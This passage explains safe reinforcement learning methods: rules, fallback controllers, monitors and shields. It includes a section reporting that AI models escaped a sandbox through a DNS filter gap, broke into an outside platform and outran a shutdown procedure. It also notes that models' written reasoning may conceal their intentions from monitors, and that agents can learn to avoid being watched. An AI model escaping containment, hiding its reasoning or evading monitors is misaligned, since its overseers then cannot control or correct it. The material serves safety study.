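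Abel and colleagues tested fixed rules in two small experiments. The first used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with an added speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for breaking it. A program blocked one group of agents from taking any action that would have exceeded the limit, while the other group faced only the penalty. After 400,000 actions, the penalty-only agents had learned to avoid high speeds and performed nearly as well as the blocked agents, but their total return over the whole of training was around five times worse. The interruptions did not appear to impair the blocked agents' learning. The results are averages over 16 runs.

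The second experiment measured speed of learning. A taxi on a 10-by-10 grid had to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. The rule forbade dropping the passenger anywhere else, with a penalty of 0.01 points for each attempt. If the taxi can leave the passenger in any cell, there are 100 positions for the taxi and 101 for the passenger (100 cells and the taxi itself), or 10,100 combinations. With the rule, the passenger can only be at the starting point, in the taxi or at the destination, which leaves 300 combinations. Two learning algorithms earned more with the rule. One of them, R-MAX, which builds a model of its environment and plans with it, practically solved the task after a few episodes.

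In both cases the rule was exactly right, because the researchers had designed the danger or knew the task completely. The experiments therefore show that correct rules help and do little harm to learning, but they do not test the effect of incorrect rules.

### Where simple rules fail

Rule 2 for the robot arm measures distance from the gripper. If the arm picks up a rod that sticks out 30 cm beyond the gripper, the tip can be 18 cm inside the no-go zone while the gripper is 12 cm outside it. No rule in the list covers this case. The writer can add one about long objects, but only after thinking of the problem or after an accident.

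Gaps like this matter more with a learning agent than with an ordinary machine, because the agent tries many variations and repeats whatever earns reward. An agent that happens to push a useful part out of the forbidden corner with a rod will do it again. The Road Runner agent found a gap in a trained blocker in the same way.

A rule can also be applied correctly to wrong inputs. Suppose somebody bumps the camera, and every reading now puts the gripper 15 cm further from the zone than it is. When the reading is 12 cm, the gripper is already 3 cm inside. Rule 1 catches this error because the joint sensors and the camera give different positions. But it doesn't catch an outdated map of the zone. If somebody moves a fence or a workstation so that people now reach into another corner, the map is wrong even though both sensors give the arm's position correctly.

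The worst known accidents of this kind happened in aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft repeatedly set off this program. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Finally, a rule can react too late. If a manager raises the arm's speed limit to 1 metre per second and leaves the other rules alone, the braking distance grows from 11.25 cm to 35 cm. Rule 2 still reacts at 12 cm, so the gripper can end up 23 cm inside the zone. The margin in Rule 2 depends on the speed limit, so the two rules can fail together even though neither is wrong on its own. The same problem arises, even if no rule changes, when the arm carries a heavy part and brakes more slowly.

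### Monitors and fallback controllers

A rule that forbids an action does not specify what the machine should do instead. A drone in a gust of wind or a car at speed needs a series of actions, each depending on the last. Engineers therefore pair a *monitor* with a *fallback controller* that is simple enough to trust. When the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback controller takes over.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers have checked thoroughly. A switch lets the complex controller act while the simple one could still rescue the system, and hands over control before a rescue becomes impossible. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a newly developed flight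 controller and a second one based on the proven control laws of the 747. In reinforcement learning, the agent takes the place of the complex controller.

The main advantage is that the safety argument does not depend on the agent, which can be a neural network that no one understands or one that has barely begun to learn. Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the switch.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch from the agent to the fallback controller. This requires predicting whether the fallback controller would succeed from the state that the agent's next action leads to. If the switch happens too late, even a perfect fallback controller cannot prevent the accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a method that makes this prediction without a prior model of how the system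 moves.

The method starts with a fallback controller and a set of *home states*, in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a pole balanced on a cart, these are states where the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly still. The controller is a simple formula:

u = u₀ − K(x − x₀)

Here x is the current state, x₀ the balanced state, u₀ the action that holds it there, and K a table of fixed numbers. The further the system is from balance, the harder the controller pushes back. At every step, the program then does the following:

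1. It predicts where the agent's proposed action would lead.
2. It predicts what would happen if the fallback controller took over for the next N steps.
3. Because the predictions are uncertain, it draws a region around each predicted state that should contain the true one with very high probability.
4. If every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the home states, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

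The agent can therefore leave the home states, as long as there is a way back. A larger N makes the safeguard less restrictive because the fallback controller has more time to return, but the extra predictions take more computing time.

The overseer sets a small permitted risk for each step, and these risks add up to a limit for the whole run. With a permitted risk of one in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a total risk of at most 10 per cent, so the theoretical guarantee is at least a 90 per cent chance that the run stays safe. This guarantee depends on the program estimating the uncertainty of its predictions fairly accurately.

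Goodall compared the method with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that try to limit how often the agent breaks the safety rules on average. The figures are the return and the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Recovery method | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3, 100% safe | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
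| Reach a target along a road with a speed limit | 23.0, 100% safe | 22.9, 97.4% | 22.9, 0% |
| Get past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9, 100% safe | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Balance a pole while moving the cart at a set speed | 30.7, 100% safe | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop without falling | 1,000, 100% safe | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

On the road, the agent obeyed the speed limit without losing any return, while PPO-Lagrangian broke it every time. On the moving cart, the agent was perfectly safe but earned only about a fifth of CPO's return and an even smaller fraction of PPO-Lagrangian's. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, since neither had a ready-made fallback controller.

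In the hopping robot task, the 100 per cent was due entirely to the fallback controller, which stepped in at every step, so the agent never controlled the robot. A return of 1,000 is what a robot earns for staying upright for 1,000 steps, without any bonus for moving forward. Goodall explains that the method's practical performance depends on the quality of the fallback controller and the size of the set of home states, and that finding a large enough set for a complex robot remains an open problem. Judging such a system requires knowing how often the fallback controller was in control, because it may be solely responsible for a perfect safety record.

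The agents also broke the safety rules early in training, before the prediction model had seen enough data. An untrained agent needs protection most at this stage, and even a few early failures are too many when an action is catastrophic. At the end of training, the agent was still unsafe without its safeguard, so the fallback controller has to stay in use.

### Learning the fallback controller

Many tasks have no trusted controller. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one alongside the agent. The agent learns to earn reward, while a second policy learns only to avoid breaking the safety rules. The agent's action goes ahead if the estimated risk of taking it and then following the second policy is below the permitted limit. Otherwise, the second policy acts.

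The method can also enforce rules that depend on the past. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image of the game does not show how long ago the agent picked up the diver, so the program also needs a counter. With RECREG, the agent earned more reward than agents trained with two competing methods and rarely broke the rules.

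When Goodall and Belardinelli gave the program the exact probabilities of every outcome, it could calculate the risk correctly from the start. In a small version of Pac-Man, it stayed safe 99.7 per cent of the time, against a target of 99. In a media-streaming task, it stayed safe 95.1 per cent of the time against a target of 96, a shortfall within the margin of error.

When the program has to learn the probabilities itself, the safety guarantee needs a great deal of data. The number of times the program must have seen each action in each state grows in proportion to

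(H/ε)²

where H is the number of steps within which a dangerous course becomes visible as an accident, and ε is the error that the program can tolerate in its estimate of the risk. With H = 20 and ε = 0.01, this factor alone is four million. The guarantee also asks for this many visits to every pair of state and action, including the dangerous ones. In experiments the method usually reached its safety target with much less data, but these measurements come from the last 100 episodes of training. They are no evidence that it prevents the first accident.

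A learned fallback policy therefore lacks one advantage of the Simplex design. Engineers could examine the simple controller before the agent took its first action, but the learned policy starts with no more training than the agent.

### Alarms for unfamiliar states

A monitor can also raise an alarm because the situation is new, even if nothing in it looks dangerous. Goodall's prediction model does this automatically. It is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every prediction a margin of uncertainty, and the margin grows with the distance from the data. With a single exact observation, the uncertainty (measured as variance) at a distance d from it is

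variance = α²(1 − exp(−d²))

where α² is the uncertainty with no data at all and d is measured in units that reflect how quickly the system's behaviour changes. At a distance of 0.1 the variance is 1 per cent of its maximum, at 0.5 it is 22 per cent, at 1 it is 63 per cent and at 2 it is 98 per cent. In an unfamiliar state the region around each predicted state becomes so large that it reaches beyond the safe states, and the fallback controller takes over.

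This is more useful than a bare warning because uncertainty counts only where it could matter. A vague prediction of the arm's next position is good enough in the middle of an empty room, but it triggers a handover near the no-go zone.

The weak point is the unit of distance, which the program estimates from past data on the assumption that behaviour changes smoothly. A patch of ice on a dry road breaks this assumption. The state just before the ice is very close to thousands of familiar ones, so the model predicts the wrong outcome with high confidence. The monitor also has to measure the feature that has changed. In the CoinRun experiments, where an agent could ask a mentor for help, alarms based on the agent's own confidence came too late because its network had learned to ignore the coin.

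### When the agent sees its reward only if a monitor reports it

Monitors can affect what an agent learns even when they never stop an action. The usual learning loop supplies a reward after every step, but in practice the agent may receive one only when a person is present to judge the action or a camera is on. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this situation. Here, "monitor" means something that reports rewards rather than raising alarms.

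In their framework, the agent makes two choices at each step, one for the task and one for the monitor, such as switching on a camera or asking a person to watch. The environment produces a reward, which the monitor either passes on to the agent or withholds. Using the monitor can also carry its own penalty. The agent must maximise the total reward, including rewards it never sees.

Treating a missing reward as zero can teach the agent to avoid being watched. Suppose the robot arm can move a part carefully, which loses 1 point for the extra time, or carelessly, which breaks the part one time in ten and loses 100 points when it does, or 10 on average. With the camera on, the agent receives average rewards of −1 and −10 and learns to be careful. With the camera off, the rewards are missing. If they are treated as zero, careful and careless moves both score 0, which is better than either scores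 with the camera on.

To fix this, the agent can estimate each reward from the times the monitor reported it, and use that estimate when the monitor reports nothing. A careless movement then counts as an average loss of 10 points whether or not the camera is on. The agent can learn the best policy this way if the monitor reports truthfully, the agent can observe every reward repeatedly, and some further conditions hold. If no camera ever covers one end of the bench, the agent can't learn the penalty for breakages there. And because it learns from observed rewards, it still has to make a mistake before it can learn the penalty for it.

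The same idea could help with takeovers. If a log recorded when the overseer was watching, a program could distinguish cases where the overseer saw an action and did not object from cases where nobody was watching.

### How OpenAI halts a training run

Monitoring and halting are now also used in training large AI models. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

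OpenAI also introduced a fixed rule for alarms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

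On 20 September, a model training in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, sent questions to an outside chatbot. It used a gap in how the network filter handled DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

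The monitor worked, but staff did not pause the run in time. The August rule required them to pause it within 42 minutes of the first question unless they had shown that the alarm was false, but the run continued for about 162 minutes. An acknowledgement only records that somebody has seen an alarm, so a safeguard that relies on it also needs a separate check that the run has ended.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the company would resume these only after validating its fixes and completing further tests in which it tried to break them. The model that got online would not resume training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for every stage from training to public release.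 The company's most advanced models now train without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

The stopping is the task of a central system that the company presents in OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

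1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and the actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they alert staff or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses.

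The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the program stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the program refuses every request until Control Room is working again. The robot arm's rules use the same default. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

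The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop. If Control Room had received an automatic order at the time of the September alert, the agent would have lost its connection to the model about 13 minutes after its first question instead of 162. Nearly all of those 13 minutes would still have come from detection, which a faster switch does not shorten. Stopping a model's output also cannot recall a message that the agent has already sent.

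Stopping a model that is already in public use may be harder. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and that it can already take models offline.

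Monitoring that reads a model's reasoning can also fail because its input is unreliable. Fortune notes research showing that the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect its actual motives or goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. If a model's written reasoning looks harmless but its actions are not, the monitor has to detect the danger from the actions alone, some of which will already have taken effect.

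## Computing a shield that looks ahead

Someone had to work out the robot arm's 12 cm margin by hand, and it became wrong when a manager raised the speed limit. A computer can work out such margins if it has a precise statement of what must never happen and a model of what the environment can do. The result is a *shield*, which removes or replaces every action that could leave the agent with no way to avoid harm later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before the agent takes its first action.

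A shield can handle catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, meaning that the agent must act well in advance to prevent them. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, while everything still looks normal. The shield calculates where the car must start slowing down instead of learning it from examples of near-accidents.

### From a safety condition to a list of safe actions

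The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heating cost low. This cost depends on the water level in a way not known in advance. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds.

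An engineer first writes the safety condition in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so XX refers to two steps ahead. The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". With one step per second, the tank needs four formulas:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows |
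| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | A valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that has just opened stays open for two more steps |

These are all *safety properties*, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite time. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), explains that a shield can still help with such goals by blocking actions that would make them impossible, such as draining the battery on the way.

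Next, the engineer makes a coarse model of the environment. It must include everything the real environment can do that affects safety, but it needs no probabilities. The tank's model contains the water level and the ranges of the two flows. It omits the heater, even though the agent has to learn about it. A shield can therefore be simple even if the agent's task is complicated.

A program then combines the condition and the model into a game. At every step, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the condition is violated. A strategy that wins against the worst possible opponent also wins against real water users, who are not trying to empty the tank. The tank's game has 602 states. This matches six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds) times 100 water levels, plus one state for a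 violated condition and one for an environment that departs from the model.

To find the states from which the agent can always stay safe, the program works backwards:

1. It marks every state that violates the safety condition.
2. It marks every further state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads to a marked state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no new states.

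The unmarked states form the *winning region*. Each has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside the region, and the shield allows all such actions and no others. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

### Why the valve may not open above 93 litres

Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would then reach 99, which is just allowed, but one at 94 would reach 100 and break the condition.

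Closing the valve stops the inflow for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. A tank holding 4 litres will still have at least 1 left, but one holding 3 can run dry. An open valve therefore has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

A valve that is already closed can wait longer. As soon as it opens, at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out, so the level stops falling. In whole litres, these are the limits for a valve that has kept its setting for three seconds:

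| Valve | May switch | Must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | At 93 litres or below | At 1 litre |
| Open | At 4 litres or above | At 98 litres or above |

An open valve must close at 98 litres because one more second of inflow could bring the level to 100.

None of these four numbers appears in the safety condition. If the engineer changes the holding time from three seconds to five, the same calculation gives 89 litres instead of 93 and 6 instead of 4.

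### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. At 95 litres with the valve closed, a preemptive shield offers only "stay closed", while a post-posed shield keeps the valve closed if the agent chooses "open".

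With a preemptive shield, the agent always makes the final choice, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. Some common algorithms have versions that can do this. A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and can't be modified. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. When the shield replaces an action, it remains an open question whether the agent should receive the reward or a penalty for the action it originally chose.

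Neither design prevents the agent from learning. If the shield follows fixed rules, the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in any such process will therefore find the best policy under the shield, provided the agent can observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open.

### What the proofs guarantee

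Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first, *correctness*, means that the agent never violates the safety condition, during training or afterwards, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. This follows from the winning region, because every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action.

*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. The shield blocks an action only when the model allows the environment a series of moves that leads to a violation whatever the agent does next. Each of those moves may have some chance of happening in the real environment, since nothing observed so far rules this out. The action could then cause a violation that no later choice would prevent, so a shield that must be safe in every environment the model permits has to block it.

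Both proofs depend on the model. If the inflow can really reach 3 litres a second instead of 2, the level can rise from 93 to 102 litres, and the tank overflows even though the shield has worked as designed. If the inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres, but the shield still blocks it. The shield is therefore "minimal" only with respect to the model. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield guarantees nothing after such a departure.

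A shield also depends on correct information about the system's current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. An error in the state, such as one caused by a bumped camera, is as dangerous with a shield as with a hand-written rule.

### The first experiments

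Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated tasks:

| Task | Safety condition | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | Never hit a wall, never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | Never hit a wall or another moving robot | 0.6 seconds | No violations, but only one version found the best route |
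| Car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| The submarine game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and don't surface early without divers | Not stated | No violations, about the same score |
| Water tank | The four formulas above | Under 1 second | Best policy found much sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, an agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward.

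A shield may need little information, as the car example shows. The agent received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only a signal indicating which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step, so this warning came about 20 steps before the car could reach the wall.

In Seaquest, agents trained on human comparisons never learned to surface for air, and a shield with a single condition solves that problem. But the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator's memory, while the agent saw only the screen. On the two grids, the model was an exact copy of the environment. The experiments therefore confirm that the method works with an accurate model and accurate inputs, as the proofs already implied, and show that it doesn't have to slow learning. They don't test how errors in the model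 or inputs affect it.

### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is perfectly safe. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, and a shield that treats the wind as an opponent may have to ground it. A *probabilistic shield* uses a model with probabilities and allows actions whose risk is low enough. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

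The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of each, and V(s′) is the chance of an accident within the remaining steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from s′ on. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most ε. The calculation covers a limited number of steps, such as the length of a flight, because anything with even a tiny fixed chance of happening at each step will happen eventually.

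Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that had a 5 per cent chance of being blown off course in each cell of a grid. They computed its shields over a horizon of 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone made a long detour around a building. With ε at 3 or 5 per cent, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

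The agent can now reach a state where every action exceeds the limit, through bad luck or because of risks it was allowed to take. Engineers then have to choose a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Suppose a drone passes three gaps between buildings. At each one it can fly through, with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, or go around safely. The overseer accepts a total risk of 10 per cent. At the first gap the shield allows the drone to fly through, because the drone can go around the other two and stay within the limit. If the drone survives, the same reasoning applies at the second gap and again at the third. A drone that flies through all three crashes with probability

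1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent

Every single decision was within the limit, but the total is almost three times as high.

An obvious remedy is to keep a record of the risks already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this cannot work perfectly. ("MDP" is short for Markov decision process.) Their counterexample is very small. Imagine that the wind sends a drone left or right with equal probability, and that on either side it can land safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The overseer accepts a total risk of 50 per cent:

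| Plan if blown left | Plan if blown right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Land | 50% | Yes |
| Land | Shortcut | 50% | Yes |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 100% | No |

Suppose the wind blows the drone left and it chooses the shortcut. The shield should allow this if the drone would have landed had the wind blown it right, and block it if the drone would have taken the shortcut there too. But the shield can't observe what the drone would have done on the right. If it allows the shortcut on both sides, it breaks the limit. If it blocks the shortcut on either side, it interferes with a plan to take the shortcut only on that side, which is within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there is a case like this in which no shield can be both safe and minimally interfering. With a limit of zero, a classical shield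 can be both.

Their own shields take away some of the agent's freedom so that the total risk stays within the limit. Such a shield might permit the shortcut on the left and always forbid the one on the right. To build one, a program starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's choices and permits each one if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. A useless risk early in the log can therefore use up the allowance for a useful one later.

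The program can also build the shield while the agent is working. The shield then blocks each new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Permitting it immediately would break the guarantee, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on agents that pursued reward without regard for safety. In one task the agent managed the power supply of a device that ran on a battery, and in the other it delivered goods by drone:

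| Shield | Power management, limit 1%: risk | Actions allowed | Drone, limit 20%: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All | 24.0% | All |
| No risk allowed | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Each step judged separately | 47.9% | Practically all | 24.0% | Practically all |
| Total limited, built from a log | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Total limited, built during use | 1.0% | 79.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

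The shield that judged each step separately did not change the risk in either case. Buyers and builders of a probabilistic shield therefore need to know whether its percentage applies to one decision or to the whole task.

The new shields do not always allow much more freedom than the zero-risk shield. When a drone moved at random in the same delivery task, they allowed no more, even with a limit of 20 per cent. They also require exact knowledge of every probability in the model.

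In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead make the agent commit in advance. It starts with a risk budget, and with every action it declares the budget it would have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current one. In the example with the wind, the drone has a budget of 50 per cent and can assign 100 per cent to the left and nothing to the right, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If the wind then blows it left, it may take the shortcut. Such a shield can permit every safe policy because the agent has also declared how much risk it would take on the side it never visits. The agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to do its task.

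### When nobody knows the probabilities

Someone may know that wind can push a drone sideways but not how often it does. The simplest solution is to estimate each probability from data and treat the estimate as exact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built this way often broke their safety limits when data were limited.

Their *robust* shield uses a range for each probability and plans for the worst value in it. If an action has caused no accident in n trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its accident rate is

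1 − 0.025^(1/n)

After 10 harmless trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 31 per cent. After 100 trials the upper limit is 3.6 per cent, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02 per cent. The method itself needs even wider ranges, because all of them must hold at once with 95 per cent confidence.

The researchers tested robust shields on two versions each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. The robust shields met their safety targets. With few samples they were overcautious and reduced the agent's reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the target. With more samples, the reward approached what an agent could earn with a perfectly known model. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes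 has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 without a failure, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than these measurements.

The samples came from a simulator because they had to include dangerous actions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need no separate data-collection phase. Their program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates while the agent learns. It computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

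An *adaptive* shield of this kind can prevent its own improvement. At first it has no data and treats almost every action as risky, and if it blocks an action, it never collects the data that would show the action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose at random among all actions. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five tasks. A random step without the shield can still be catastrophic, so this method reduces accidents in training but does not rule them out.

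In a task where the agent flew between checkpoints near a gravity well, the trained policy crashed in about 4 per cent of episodes with an adaptive shield and in 99.2 per cent without one. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, 8.3 per cent of episodes were still unsafe with the shield. The shield had forced the agent to keep to the first tolerable route it found, because there was too little data about any other.

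The experiments also show how much depends on the number of steps that a shield looks ahead. In a task called "crossroads", the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed risk, and then had to follow its choice for 100 steps:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | 5.12 |

A shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than one that looked 6 steps ahead, and neither was better than no shield. Looking too far ahead can also lower the reward. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 4.0 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward fell from 8.27 to 1.24.

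Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, try to look ahead without a model of how the environment changes. Their agent chooses between manoeuvres of several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Hand-written rules give the probability that each step is safe, and a neural network learns from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre is to stay safe. If a manoeuvre has five steps and each is 99 per cent safe, the whole manoeuvre has a 0.99⁵ ≈ 95 per cent chance of staying safe. On a simulated city map with a school and a military zone, the agent had 87 per cent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, and 83 per cent fewer than one trained with a standard method for limiting violations. When the network had already learned from earlier driving, violations fell almost to zero.

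This shield only makes unsafe choices less likely. It multiplies the agent's preference for each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety and then rescales the results. If the agent has equal preferences for two manoeuvres that are 99 and 50 per cent safe, it still chooses the more dangerous one about a third of the time. The tests also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. To prevent a catastrophic action, an overseer would need an additional safeguard that blocks it outright.

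### Large and continuous tasks

A shield needs a model with a manageable number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but realistic tasks can have far more. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each of these twelve quantities into only ten steps gives 10¹², or a thousand billion, states. Leaving out whatever does not affect safety reduces the number, as it did with the water heater, but a person has to be sure that the omitted details do not affect safety.

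Angles and speeds also vary continuously, while the 2017 method works with separate states. Some methods divide the range of values into cells and treat each cell as a state. Others use logic that can handle numbers directly, or enclose all the positions a machine could reach in simple geometric shapes and check that these avoid the danger. All of these approaches make the calculation harder. A recovery method that tests only whether one given fallback controller could still save the system needs less computation, but it may stop the agent in states from which a better controller would have escaped.

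If the agent can see only part of the state, finding the best policy is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, although a program can still compute a cautious shield in some cases. Most questions about whether several independent agents are safe together also have no general algorithm. Existing shields for such groups rely on special assumptions or a central controller.

### Making shields easier to build and check

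Until recently, a researcher who wanted a shield needed training in formal logic and had to write the software that connected it to the learning agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a free software library that builds and connects a shield with three commands in an ordinary training script. The first writes the model, the second computes the shield from a safety condition and a risk limit, and the third places the shield around the environment.

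They tried it on two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava. It had only a few accidents with shields set to risk limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent, while an unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, a shield that allowed no risk kept the agent away from a patrolling opponent that the unshielded agent never learned to avoid.

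The library generates the model automatically only for its own family of grid worlds. For any other task, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states, and an error in either invalidates the guarantee. The current version also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small tasks.

Such errors are hard to find because a finished shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into short decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. One tree shows how dangerous the current situation is, and another shows which actions the shield permits there. If the overseer asks why the shield forbids an action, the program shows the most likely ways that action would lead to an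 accident.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the explanation might have three parts. First, the situation is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. Second, only braking is safe because the distance is below 5 metres. The last part shows that if the car keeps its speed for one more step, it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes afterwards.

The trees are much smaller than the tables:

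| Simulated motorway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the tree for situations | Average nodes in a tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
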